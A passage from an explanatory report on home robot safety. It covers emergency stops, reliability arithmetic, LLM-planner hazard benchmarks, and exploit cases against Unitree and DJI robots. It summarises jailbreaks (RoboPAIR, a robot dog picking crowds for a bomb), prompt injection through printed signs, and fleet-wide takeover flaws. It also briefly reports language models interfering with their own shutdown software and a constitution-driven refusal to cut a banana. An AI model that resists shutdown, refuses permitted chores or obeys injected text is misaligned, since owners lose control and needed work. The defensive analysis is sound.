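A strict distance rule would also make the robot useless for many jobs. Melonee Wise of Agility Robotics told Tech Briefs that the core value of a humanoid is to touch things, which is hard if its safety principle is never to touch anything. A robot that always stays 0.3 m from people can't put a pair of glasses into someone's hand. It has to come closer for a handover, and the software that controls when it does so can also make mistakes, in which case the limits on contact force have to protect the person.

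Other dangers can't be measured by distance. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but harmful onto a hand. Most runtime checks were not designed for such dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that even in self-driving cars, runtime checks mainly cover collisions and safe paths, and it proposes checking the high-level command as well.

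### Three ways to stop a robot

When the automatic limits fail, a person needs a way to stop the robot. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists the three kinds of stop that an international electrical standard defines. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

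ISO accepts only stop categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. Category 2 is for changing the operating mode, not for danger, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor. An emergency stop must last until someone resets it by hand where it was triggered, and the reset may only permit a restart, not cause one. For a companion robot, that should mean that no server can set it moving again after its owner has pressed the button.

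A 3 kg desk robot can safely use category 0. It rests on its base with or without power, so at worst its arm drops. A 0.3 kg arm that falls 15 cm releases about 0.4 joules. If the joints turn freely without power, they also release a trapped finger.

A walking humanoid can't stay upright without power. Even one as small as Sprout would release about 120 joules as it fell, and it could land on the person who pressed the button to cut its power. MIT Technology Review reports that a study group at the engineering association IEEE named tipping over as the main safety problem for humanoids.

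Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that adding an external safety controller to Digit, the company's full-size humanoid, created a new danger, because the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also takes effect if the connection drops. It still keeps every Digit it has deployed behind barriers.

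According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), China's new humanoid standard requires a robot that loses its connection to default to a safe state, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms. Freezing works when the robot is standing on both feet, but it can cause a fall if the robot is in mid-stride.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) treat an emergency stop as a movement the robot has to complete. A fallback controller keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a stable stance. The controller can't do this from every state, so they trained a network in simulation to estimate, moment by moment, whether a stop would still succeed. If the estimate drops too low, the robot can stop itself before a fall becomes unavoidable.

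In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) simulated 179,650 emergency stops of a Unitree G1, starting from poses and speeds in recordings of human movement. The robot ended up standing in 96.4% of them, but about 6,400 stops failed. At speeds below 2 m/s, which is faster than a companion robot should walk indoors, the success rate stayed above 94%.

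Their system tries to predict those failures and, when it expects one, makes the robot sink down with stiffened joints instead. Of the stops it approved, 99.78% worked, and it wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that were bound to fail. If both figures cover the same trials, it also rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked. That caution may be sensible when a failed stop means an uncontrolled fall, but a robot that often drops to the floor needs clear space around it.

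In both studies, a successful stop ends with the robot standing, which takes power. Cutting the power then would make the robot fall, and leaving it on makes this a category 2 stop. To complete a category 1 stop, a humanoid has to kneel, sit or lie down before the motors switch off.

### A switch that doesn't depend on the software

The columnist in Mint asks for an off switch that works without Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's cooperation. The case for it is strong. A voice command fails if the speech recogniser mishears, and an app fails if the phone is in another room. The staff who wrestled with the dancing robot in Cupertino had no hands free to use a menu. In tests, language models have also interfered with software meant to shut them down. A switch that physically disconnects the motors works whatever the software is doing, and a visitor can use it without instructions.

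The main objection to a plain power switch is that it makes a walking robot fall. The owner may also have to reach past moving limbs to press it. Rainbow Robotics puts the emergency button on the rear of its four-legged robot, and pressing it makes the joints resist movement so that the legs don't go limp. The company warns users to allow about a metre for the robot to stop on flat ground, which is a long way in a hallway. A wireless button can be pressed from a distance but depends on a radio link. Children will also press any red button they can reach, perhaps while the robot is carrying hot food.

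These objections matter little for a desk robot, which should simply have a switch. For a walking robot, the button could signal a separate safety processor, which makes the robot sit down, while a hardware timer cuts motor power three seconds later even if neither computer responds. In the worst case the robot still falls, but people nearby have had three seconds to move away. Sitting down requires software, so only the final power cut can be independent of it.

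### A hundred mistakes a day

Rachman and colleagues give a simple illustration of how reliable such a robot would have to be. If it makes 10,000 movements a day and 99% of them go as intended, it makes

10,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 100 mistakes a day

Longer jobs are more likely to go wrong, because each movement is another chance to make a mistake. If mistakes are independent and each movement succeeds with probability p, the probability of completing a job of n movements without a mistake is pⁿ.

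| Success rate per movement | Mistakes a day | Chance of no mistake in a 100-movement job |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 99% |

Most of these mistakes would be harmless. The robot might miss a block and try again, or put a book on the wrong shelf. A mistake is more dangerous if it involves more energy, can't be undone or isn't noticed in time. Dropping a pan of boiling soup is dangerous for the first two reasons. Putting a pill in the wrong compartment of a pill box takes almost no force, and no speed cap or distance rule would prevent it, but someone may swallow the pill the next morning before anyone notices the mistake.

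If only one mistake in 10,000 could injure someone, a robot that made 100 mistakes a day would make a dangerous one about every 100 days, and a fleet of 10,000 would make 100 dangerous mistakes a day. Civil aviation requires a far lower rate. Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours for calling a failure "extremely improbable". Ten thousand home robots running ten hours a day would need 27 years to log that many hours. No maker could demonstrate such a rate by testing alone, but a home robot doesn't need to meet it if it can't hurt anyone badly.

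A monitor can make dangerous mistakes much rarer, but only if it fails at different times from the planner. If the planner proposes a dangerous movement once a day and an independent monitor misses one in a thousand, one gets through about every three years. If both rely on the same camera and it can't detect a child on the floor, they will fail together. Adding a second complex program won't necessarily prevent this. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, Foo says the article's main conclusion is that a system needs a simple and reliable core, which matters more than how many different programs it has.

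A success rate alone is a poor basis for deciding how much a robot may do on its own. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time can reasonably be left to put soft toys in a box, provided that it is light and slow and has a monitor that keeps it away from the stairs. That rate is far too low for sorting pills, so a person should check every compartment or do the sorting themselves.

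## What goes wrong when a language model decides what the robot does?

A safety monitor can stop a robot at the top of the stairs without information about why it was going there, but it is much less help with an instruction such as "pour the water". Pouring water over a live socket strip can give someone a shock or start a fire, even though the arm uses the same motion, speed and force as when it safely fills a cup.

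### One instruction, two outcomes

Semantic safety means avoiding actions that are dangerous because of what they mean in context. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a large set of common-sense limits that is hard to list in full. For example, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove or give peanuts to a person with a nut allergy.

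| Instruction | Harmless if | Dangerous if | What the robot has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pour the water" | A cup is under the jug | A socket strip is under the jug | What is below, and whether it is live |
| "Give him the cup" | The drink is cold | The coffee is fresh and he is two years old | The temperature and his age |
| "Put the teddy away" | The shelf is free | The nearest free surface is a hot hob | Whether the hob is still hot |
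| "Bring Grandma her pills" | The next dose is due | She took it an hour ago | Which pills are hers, and when she last took them |

A camera may be enough for a robot to tell a cup from a socket strip, but it can't show whether a woman took her pills before the robot came into the room. The robot would need a reliable record of doses or a person who knows. Asking the woman may not help if she has dementia.

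Even with good information, the planner can put steps in the wrong order. It might pour a liquid before moving the socket strip, so everything ends up in the right place but the socket is wet.

### Why refusals learned from text may not be enough

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and many of these can be recognised from the words alone. Instructions for building a bomb, for example, are dangerous whoever asks for them. But a robot asked to "pour the water" can't tell from the words alone whether doing so is safe. According to GRASP Lab, Robey, Ravichandran, Pappas and colleagues argue in a 2026 article in *Science Robotics* that robots need to recognise when what is in the room makes a reasonable request dangerous.

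The output is different too. A planner like the one for Sprout produces a series of calls, such as "go to the table" and "pick up the bottle", and each call can be harmless even if the whole series is harmful. A vision-language-action model below the planner produces movements. It learns them largely from demonstrations of people completing tasks, which rarely include a refusal. A robot could therefore say that it won't pour the water while its arm pours it, unless its designers have made the arm's movements depend on that answer.

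### Can the models recognise danger?

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to test this. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, used an image generator to add a hazard such as a chainsaw or a small child, and had a language model write instructions for the altered scene. They based other questions on injury reports from American hospitals. The model under test had to judge whether each instruction was undesirable, and the researchers compared its answers with people's.

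Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the questions from injury reports, both Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo scored about 90%. The score counts wrong refusals and wrong approvals equally, although approving a knife for a toddler could do far more harm than refusing to slice a carrot.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. In one scenario, based on a real case, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model had to name the most likely injury and its severity, then judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

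| Task in ASIMOV-2.0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury from a written description | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge what an action would do to the risk | 74% correct for the best model |
| Recognise risks in video | 27% below its text score for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40% below for GPT-5 |
| Find the last moment to prevent the injury, to within half a second | 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
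| Point only to objects that the robot can safely handle | Wrong in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The 92.3% is weak evidence of how well a robot would do, because the person who wrote the description had already noticed the pill, which is the hardest part. A robot has to find it in a moving picture. The last row is also relevant to homes, because the models often chose objects that exceeded the robot's physical limits, even though they had received those limits in writing, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm.

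The models that fit on board a robot are the small, fast ones, and small models generally did worse. GPT-5-mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at naming the injury.

### Getting the order right

Asking a model questions about a scene doesn't test how it handles a whole chore. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts models in charge of a simulated household robot with 18 basic skills, such as opening a cupboard and putting an object down. The 161 scenarios contain 388 safety risks, some of which appear only as the robot works. For example, when the task is to put an apple on a plate, stains on the plate are hidden until the robot opens the cupboard.

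The simulator checks each precaution at the moment it matters, so wiping the plate after putting the apple on it counts as a failure, even though the final scene looks fine.

With only a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 42.5% safely. It took 90.5% of the precautions needed after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 30.3% of those needed before one, such as moving a bottle of oil away from the burner. A robot can remember that it lit the stove and needs to turn it off, but it has to notice the oil near the burner before it can move it.

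The models did much better when Lu and colleagues told them exactly which hazards to deal with. GPT-4o then met 91.2% of the safety conditions that came up. It could mostly plan around a danger once told about it, so the main weakness was noticing dangers. No people move around in the simulation, so it doesn't test situations such as a toddler walking up to the stove halfway through a task.

### Discrimination and harmful orders

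A model can also make a bad decision because of who is in front of the robot. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave two models unfinished sentences about a robot's choices. They changed only the description of the person and measured the probability each model assigned to each ending.

GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people in a task about working together. When choosing whom to ask to cook dinner, it almost always chose a non-disabled person over a disabled one, whatever the disability. For the robot's facial expression, it chose pity towards a blind person and happiness or a neutral look towards most others. Mistral 7B, a small model that can run locally, rated Muslim and Palestinian people as highly likely to be a security risk.

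A designer can avoid some of this by keeping such descriptions out of the model's input. That is difficult for a companion robot because its user will probably mention her blindness or her religion within a week. She would be right to resent a robot that looks sad whenever she speaks.

In the second half of the study, Azeem and colleagues asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate whether 31 harmful tasks were acceptable for a robot. HuggingChat, running Llama 2, accepted 10, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted 8, Gemini accepted 3 and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1. All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or a walking stick. Two rejected a task called sexual predation but accepted one described as secretly photographing people in a shower room. This is a serious weakness in a robot, because people giving orders describe actions and don't usually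 name the crime.

Azeem and colleagues conclude that none of the four models is safe for general use in a robot, because they count a single failure as disqualifying. That rule is sensible for a machine that can act on the model's answer, but the results come from one run of a written questionnaire, with no robot involved. The study also counts it as a failure if a model rates a harmful task as feasible, which is less convincing, because a model that rates theft as feasible may still refuse to carry it out.

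### Jailbreaks and misleading signs

Nobody was trying to trick the model in those tests, but people can also attack a model with a jailbreak, an input that gets it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The best-known attack of this kind on robots is RoboPAIR, which Robey and colleagues published in 2024. Sermanet and colleagues report that it had a 100% success rate when Robey's team tried it on a self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a robot dog.

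Barez describes similar tests that he and his colleagues ran using only text, without hacking any hardware. The robots easily rejected openly malicious commands, such as an order to hit a person. After a jailbreak, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

Most owners have no reason to jailbreak their own robot, though a bored teenager or an abusive partner might. Prompt injection is harder to guard against because the owner doesn't have to take part. The attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, sees or hears, and a home is full of letters, packaging and television. In *CHAI*, Luis Burbano and colleagues showed in 2025 that printed signs could mislead a drone's tracking system in up to 95.5% of trials and a driving model in 81.8%. The signs also worked on a small real vehicle. The researchers didn't test a home robot, but one with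 a camera and a similar model could read a sign just as well.

### Newer models and newer tests

Developers have since released successors to all these models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) presents a robot planning model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to IT Brief UK, the company describes the model as its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0. This is a developer's claim about its own model on its own benchmark, but the benchmark is public, so others can repeat the test.

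The tests are changing as well. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which covers how a model handles uncertainty while directing a robot. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,092 tasks about a single moment with 540 about longer sequences, because yes-or-no questions don't show whether a model understands a hazard.

*LEASH* (2026) tests a safeguard for robots run by recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, in 3,312 simulated runs and 143 runs with a real arm. People judged the outcomes. The researchers left GPT-6 Luna out of the real-arm tests because it had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary trials. A recent model can therefore still be unfit to control an arm, and we can't tell from the old failure rates how common that is.

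### Written rules

One defence is to give the model a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that it reads before each decision. Sermanet and colleagues had a language model write rules to prevent imagined accidents, then look for a case in which each rule would do harm and amend it. Asimov's First Law, for example, forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop a robot surgeon from operating. The amended version allows for minimising harm.

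Researchers compared 339 constitutions, or sets of written rules, on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also ran a second, adversarial mode to imitate a model that someone has corrupted. In this mode, they told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people, normal mode | Agreement with people, adversarial mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
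| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two rules about a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the last row. In normal use, that constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points, and two short rules did slightly better. Even that gain is uncertain, because the model without a constitution answered a vaguer question. Long, specific rules helped far more when the model was corrupt. For example, a rule against leaving a fenced area still works if the model's idea of "good" is reversed.

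The longest constitution is about as long as a short novel, and processing it before every decision would slow the robot down. Rules also cause needless refusals. In a live demonstration, the model refused to cut a banana because of a rule protecting fragile items. The percentages measure agreement with people's judgements, so they don't show how many chores a robot would still finish while following the rules.

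### A checker between the planner and the motors

A constitution in the planner's input fails if an attacker gets the planner to ignore it. A separate checker can block the finished plan before the motors move. This resembles runtime assurance, except that the checker has to judge the plan's meaning as well as distance and speed.

Sermanet and colleagues tried a simple check on seven dangerous driving commands from RoboPAIR. They assumed that the attack had already worked and asked a second model whether each command was acceptable. With no constitution or extra prompting, the model judged five of the seven correctly. It caught all seven with the best constitutions, and also with no constitution when it was prompted to reason first and reminded that the situation was real. Seven cases are too few to choose between these methods.

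RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues presented in 2025, is a more complete design. A trusted language model receives general safety rules and the robot's map of its surroundings, but not the user's words, so a jailbreak can't reach it through them. The model turns the rules into precise constraints for that place, such as "never enter the room where the child is asleep while carrying a hot drink". A second program checks the robot's plan against these constraints and changes it as little as possible to make it comply. Under attack, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, with no reported loss of performance on safe plans.

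That is the best result among these defences, though 2.5% still means one unsafe plan in 40 under attack. The defence also depends on an accurate map. If the robot has labelled a bottle of bleach as lemonade, the checker will approve serving it. Sermanet and colleagues similarly point out that no constitution can help a robot that receives only text if someone tells it that the bomb on its back is a cake.

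### Thinking first, and training on danger

A less demanding defence is to have the planner list the hazards before it starts. Lu and colleagues compared this with their general reminder, and the following breakdown is derived from their success rates.

| Model and instruction | Finished safely | Finished with a safety breach | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 33.8% | 47.5% | 18.7% |
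| GPT-4o, lists hazards first | 33.8% | 20.0% | 46.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general reminder | 38.8% | 37.5% | 23.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lists hazards first | 33.8% | 22.5% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 42.5% | 36.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists hazards first | 52.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-4o finished far fewer tasks unsafely, but it failed more often instead of finishing more tasks safely. That may be a good tradeoff for a robot near a stove, but nearly half the chores would go undone, and the owner might well switch the feature off. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe completions fell by less, but it finished more tasks safely and left only slightly more undone, so the tradeoff depends on the model.

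Developers can also train models on examples of danger. Jindal and colleagues included reasoning about a robot's physical limits in their examples, and the resulting models beat all the leading general models on the team's safety questions. But in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google's robot-reasoning models scored about the same as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash, even after further training on ASIMOV data. Cui and colleagues have since assembled 40,000 training examples. All these scores come from answering questions, so researchers still need to measure how such training affects the way a robot does chores.

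Robey and colleagues recommend combining rules, checks at several stages and safety training, so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole robot. The evidence supports this approach. Rules help most against a corrupted model, a separate checker can still work when the planner is jailbroken, and training may help a model account for the oil beside the burner. However, all three can fail if the robot doesn't detect the oil.

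### Is a weak robot safe whatever it decides?

Engineers haven't fully solved collisions. The contact limits don't cover small children, humanoids still fall on people, and a sensor can miss a baby on the floor. Some developers also guard against bad decisions by the model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes reasoning about semantic safety as one layer above the systems that avoid collisions. But the two kinds of protection differ greatly in quality. An engineer can measure the force of a robot's arm and compare it with a limit in newtons, whereas a family can't tell from 88% agreement on a set of questions whether the robot is safe in their kitchen.

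Safety engineers can reply that weak hardware also limits the harm from bad decisions. If a jailbroken model ordered Sprout to swing a full cast-iron pan at someone, the pan would probably slip out of the robot's weak grippers. This protection works even if the robot doesn't understand the scene, and against mistakes that nobody has thought of. For a robot near children, it is a more valuable safeguard than any constitution tested so far.

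Even a weak robot can cause harm that doesn't depend on its strength. A robot that can carry a cup can also carry the wrong pill box, give hot coffee to a toddler or move a walking stick out of reach. A tabletop robot with no arms can wrongly tell a woman with dementia that she hasn't taken her tablets, and she may take them twice.

For dangers like these, the maker can keep the model from making the decision. For example, a pharmacist could fill a locked dispenser that opens only when a dose is due, and the robot could carry the dispenser to the person. If the model sent the robot at the wrong time, the dispenser would stay locked.

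## Who has taken control of robots from outside, and how far did they get?

A plan checker or a locked pill dispenser protects people from bad decisions by the robot's own planner, but someone who breaks into the robot's computer can bypass the planner and command the motors directly. Since 2025, security researchers have shown several times that they could do this without touching the robot, and some of the faults they found affected thousands of robots at once. Most of the machines were robot dogs, humanoids and vacuum cleaners, but companion robots use the same kinds of radios, apps and servers.

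### The hidden service in the Go1

Unitree marketed its Go1 robot dog as a companion for consumers and sold it in the US for less than $4,000. The Go1 contained a remote-access service that started whenever the robot did. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), reports that Unitree's documentation didn't mention the service and that owners couldn't choose whether it ran. Technicians often use such services to maintain machines from a distance. A single key gave access to every Go1 connected to the service.

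Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered the service while tinkering with their own robots. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, 1,919 devices had connected to it at some point, though only two were still active. Some of the 1,919 belonged to universities such as MIT and Princeton.

Anyone with the key could watch a connected Go1's live camera without logging in. If the owner had kept the factory password, which was the same on every Go1, the intruder could also control the robot completely and try to reach other devices on the home network. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), the two researchers confirmed the flaw on each other's robots and reported no victims.

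Unitree received a first public warning on 2 December 2023. It withdrew the key 477 days later, on 23 March 2025, two days after the researchers published their findings. AHA! still advises owners to disable the service because Unitree could issue a new key. Changing the password is less useful than it sounds because some of the robot's own programs rely on the old one, according to Heise's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*.

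Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the key to another company's service. It said that it had shut the service down and that its newer robots were unaffected. Makris told Axios that he couldn't tell whether Unitree had deliberately built a way in for surveillance or had just programmed the robot sloppily.

### UniPwn

The newer robots had a different flaw, UniPwn, which Makris and Finisterre disclosed on 20 September 2025. It was in the Bluetooth channel that owners use to connect a Unitree robot to their Wi-Fi, and it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Hackaday describes three faults: every robot used the same encryption keys, the check on who was connecting was trivial, and the robot could run text entered during setup as a command.

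Nobody has published a count of the affected robots. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) says that the flaw was present in every unit of the four models with current firmware, the low-level software that runs a robot's computers and motors. According to the US government's vulnerability database, NVD (2025), the four models share firmware, so one mistake affected both a robot dog and a humanoid as tall as an adult.

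An intruder within Bluetooth range could gain root access, which gives full control over the robot's software. Makris told IEEE Spectrum (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025) that an attacker could then steal data and secretly block firmware updates. The researchers called the flaw "wormable" because an infected robot could find and infect other Unitree robots nearby without human help. Their published proof of concept only restarted a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautions that real spread would depend on how owners set up and update their robots. The reports describe no injuries and no attack on a stranger's robot.

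The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. They tried LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* (2025). In July the company told them a fix might take years, then stopped answering. Nine days after the flaw became public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. AHA! checked the recent updates on 7 October and found that they did not fix the flaw.

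Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Unitree also said its robots work offline by default. That is a fair answer to worries about data going to its servers, but it doesn't protect against UniPwn, which attacks over Bluetooth and needs no internet connection.

### The G1 again, in August 2026

The security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and published two more ways to gain root access on 27 August 2026. One starts from the robot's network and goes through its chatbot service, which didn't properly check the files it received. The other starts from within Bluetooth range. Both affect the G1 EDU, the education and research version, with firmware up to 1.5.2, according to *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) and its companion entry from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute.

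The Bluetooth attack depended on a fault in Unitree's cloud. A G1 protects its setup commands with a key, which it sends out only in encrypted form for Unitree's servers to decrypt. The servers decrypted it for anyone with a free account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a compromised G1 could use the same method on others within range, but Laflamme tested it on only two robots in one room.

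Laflamme wrote that an intruder with root access could spy through the robot, replace its AI models or switch off its collision detection. Weak motors and soft covers would still protect people after such an attack, but a speed limit set in software might not.

Unitree handled this report much better. It added the missing ownership check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report, and paid him $5,000. He called the cooperation close to ideal. The faults in the robot's own software take longer to fix, and on 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware release had fixed either flaw (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). The server fix should stop an infected robot from obtaining the keys of strangers' robots. But an account can still obtain the keys of robots registered to it, so if a laboratory had twenty G1s on one account, someone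 who stole its password could probably take control of all twenty.

### Thousands of vacuum cleaners, and then companion robots

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that proved he was its owner. The servers accepted that token for other people's vacuums too.

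In a live demonstration in February 2026, a man used his laptop to list 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries within nine minutes, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. With only the serial number of a journalist's vacuum, he could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and he produced an accurate floor plan of the home.

Azdoufal says he was able to drive other people's vacuums and to watch and listen through them, and that he tried this with a friend. DJI had blocked that access by the time of his demonstration, and he showed live video only from his own vacuum. Headlines about a man who controlled 7,000 vacuums therefore somewhat overstate what witnesses saw. DJI accepts that strangers could in theory have watched live video, but it attributes nearly all the activity it found to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful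 of potential exceptions".

DJI released its main fixes on 8 and 10 February. About half an hour before the demonstration, it had told The Verge that the problem was solved, but thousands of devices were still reporting to Azdoufal's laptop during the demonstration. A separate flaw let him view his own vacuum's video without its security PIN, and DJI fixed that by late February. It promised a broader upgrade within a month and paid $30,000 for one discovery, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026). DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its own staff had found the fault in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. The same post lists three security certifications that the Romo already held, but these had not prevented the fault.

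DJI also pointed out that the vacuums encrypted everything they sent. This kind of encryption stops people from eavesdropping on data on its way to the server, but it doesn't stop another customer whom the server lets in.

In October, Azdoufal found a larger case, this time at Energize Lab, which makes small companion robots. He could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's entire active fleet, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). That is about 190 conversations for each of the 68,000 robots, which were also open to remote takeover. An intruder who knows what a lonely person has told a desk robot, and can speak through it, could do serious harm without physical force.

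### Has anyone done it with bad intentions?

The Unitree and DJI cases were demonstrations by people who reported what they found, but at least one takeover of home robots was malicious. In 2024, according to The Verge, hackers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums, used them to chase pets and shouted racist slurs through them. Losing control of a vacuum cleaner is fairly harmless, but the hackers wanted to frighten people in their homes and needed only an ordinary consumer robot to do it.

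There is no public evidence that criminals have used the Unitree flaws. The Go1 flaw is not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025). Despite its title, Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Vulnerabilities* attributes all known use of the two 2026 flaws to security researchers.

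The lack of known attacks is only limited reassurance. A company may notice an intruder in its network logs, but few families could tell that someone was watching through their robot dog. The lack of attacks is also probably due more to the small number of vulnerable humanoids in homes than to good security, and that number will grow.

### Why one fault can open a whole fleet

Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots, each with a 1% chance of being broken into in a given year. If every robot has its own key and the break-ins are independent, intruders get into about 100 robots a year, and hardly ever more than 130. If all the robots share one key, the average is still 100 a year, but intruders get into none of them in 99 years out of 100 and all 10,000 in the remaining year. One intruder could then have access to the whole fleet at once.

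A shared fault also saves the intruder work. The total effort is

effort = work to find the fault + number of robots × extra work per robot

The servers accepted a single token for all 7,000 vacuums, so Azdoufal did not have to work on each one separately. Once he had the token, his laptop listed a new device about every 0.08 seconds.

Infection spreads more slowly over Bluetooth because a robot can only infect others within range. If n homes are within range of an infected robot, and a share s of them have a vulnerable robot of the same make, the infected robot infects R = n × s others on average. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after infecting about 1 / (1 − R) robots, including the first.

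| Place | Share with a vulnerable robot | R | Robots infected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of flats, 8 homes in range | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | About 1 |
| The same block | 1 in 10 | 0.8 | About 5 |
| The same block | 1 in 4 | 2 | May continue until it runs out of robots in range |
| Laboratory with 20 robots in one room | All | 19 | All 20 |

These figures assume that every attempt succeeds and that the robots stay at home. They also count some neighbours twice, so a real outbreak would be smaller. In the second row, if half the owners install a fix, R falls to 0.4 and the outbreak shrinks to fewer than two robots. For now, a Bluetooth worm is mainly a danger to laboratories, warehouses and repair centres, while a fault in a maker's server exposes every connected home, however far away it is.

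### The same few mistakes

Using one secret for every unit is the most basic of these mistakes, because anyone who buys a single robot can take it apart and extract the secret for all of them. Unitree made this mistake with the Go1's password, the UniPwn keys and its software updates. In February 2026, AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) disclosed that outsiders could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware files, so they could alter an update and the robot would still trust it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the flaw seemed to affect all of Unitree's current products, though there was no publicly known way to insert an altered update into the delivery process.

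The standard remedy is a digital signature. The maker signs each update with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the robot holds only a public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. Someone who takes the robot apart therefore finds nothing that would help them forge an update.

DJI's and Unitree's servers also failed to check who owned a robot. They confirmed only that a person was a customer. A tester with two accounts and two robots could have found both faults in an afternoon by using one account to try to reach the other account's robot. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), on the website Modern Robotics & A.I., lists a problem that sounds similar, in which Shark vacuums could command each other.

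Ordinary measures would have stopped each of these attacks or kept it to a single robot.

| Case | What would have stopped it | What an intruder could still have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Go1 | Remote access that stays off until the owner turns it on, and a different password for each robot | Stealing one owner's password |
| UniPwn | A different key for each robot, and Bluetooth setup that opens only after someone presses a button on the robot | Taking over a robot they could touch |
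| G1, August 2026 | An ownership check on the server, and a robot that checks the length and content of what it receives | Stealing the account of one owner |
| Unitree's updates | Digital signatures | Stealing the private key from Unitree |
| DJI | A server that checks each token against the robot it asks for | Stealing one owner's token |

The private key is the exception in the last column, because anyone who steals it can sign an update for the whole fleet. Makers have to guard it far more carefully than anything inside a robot.

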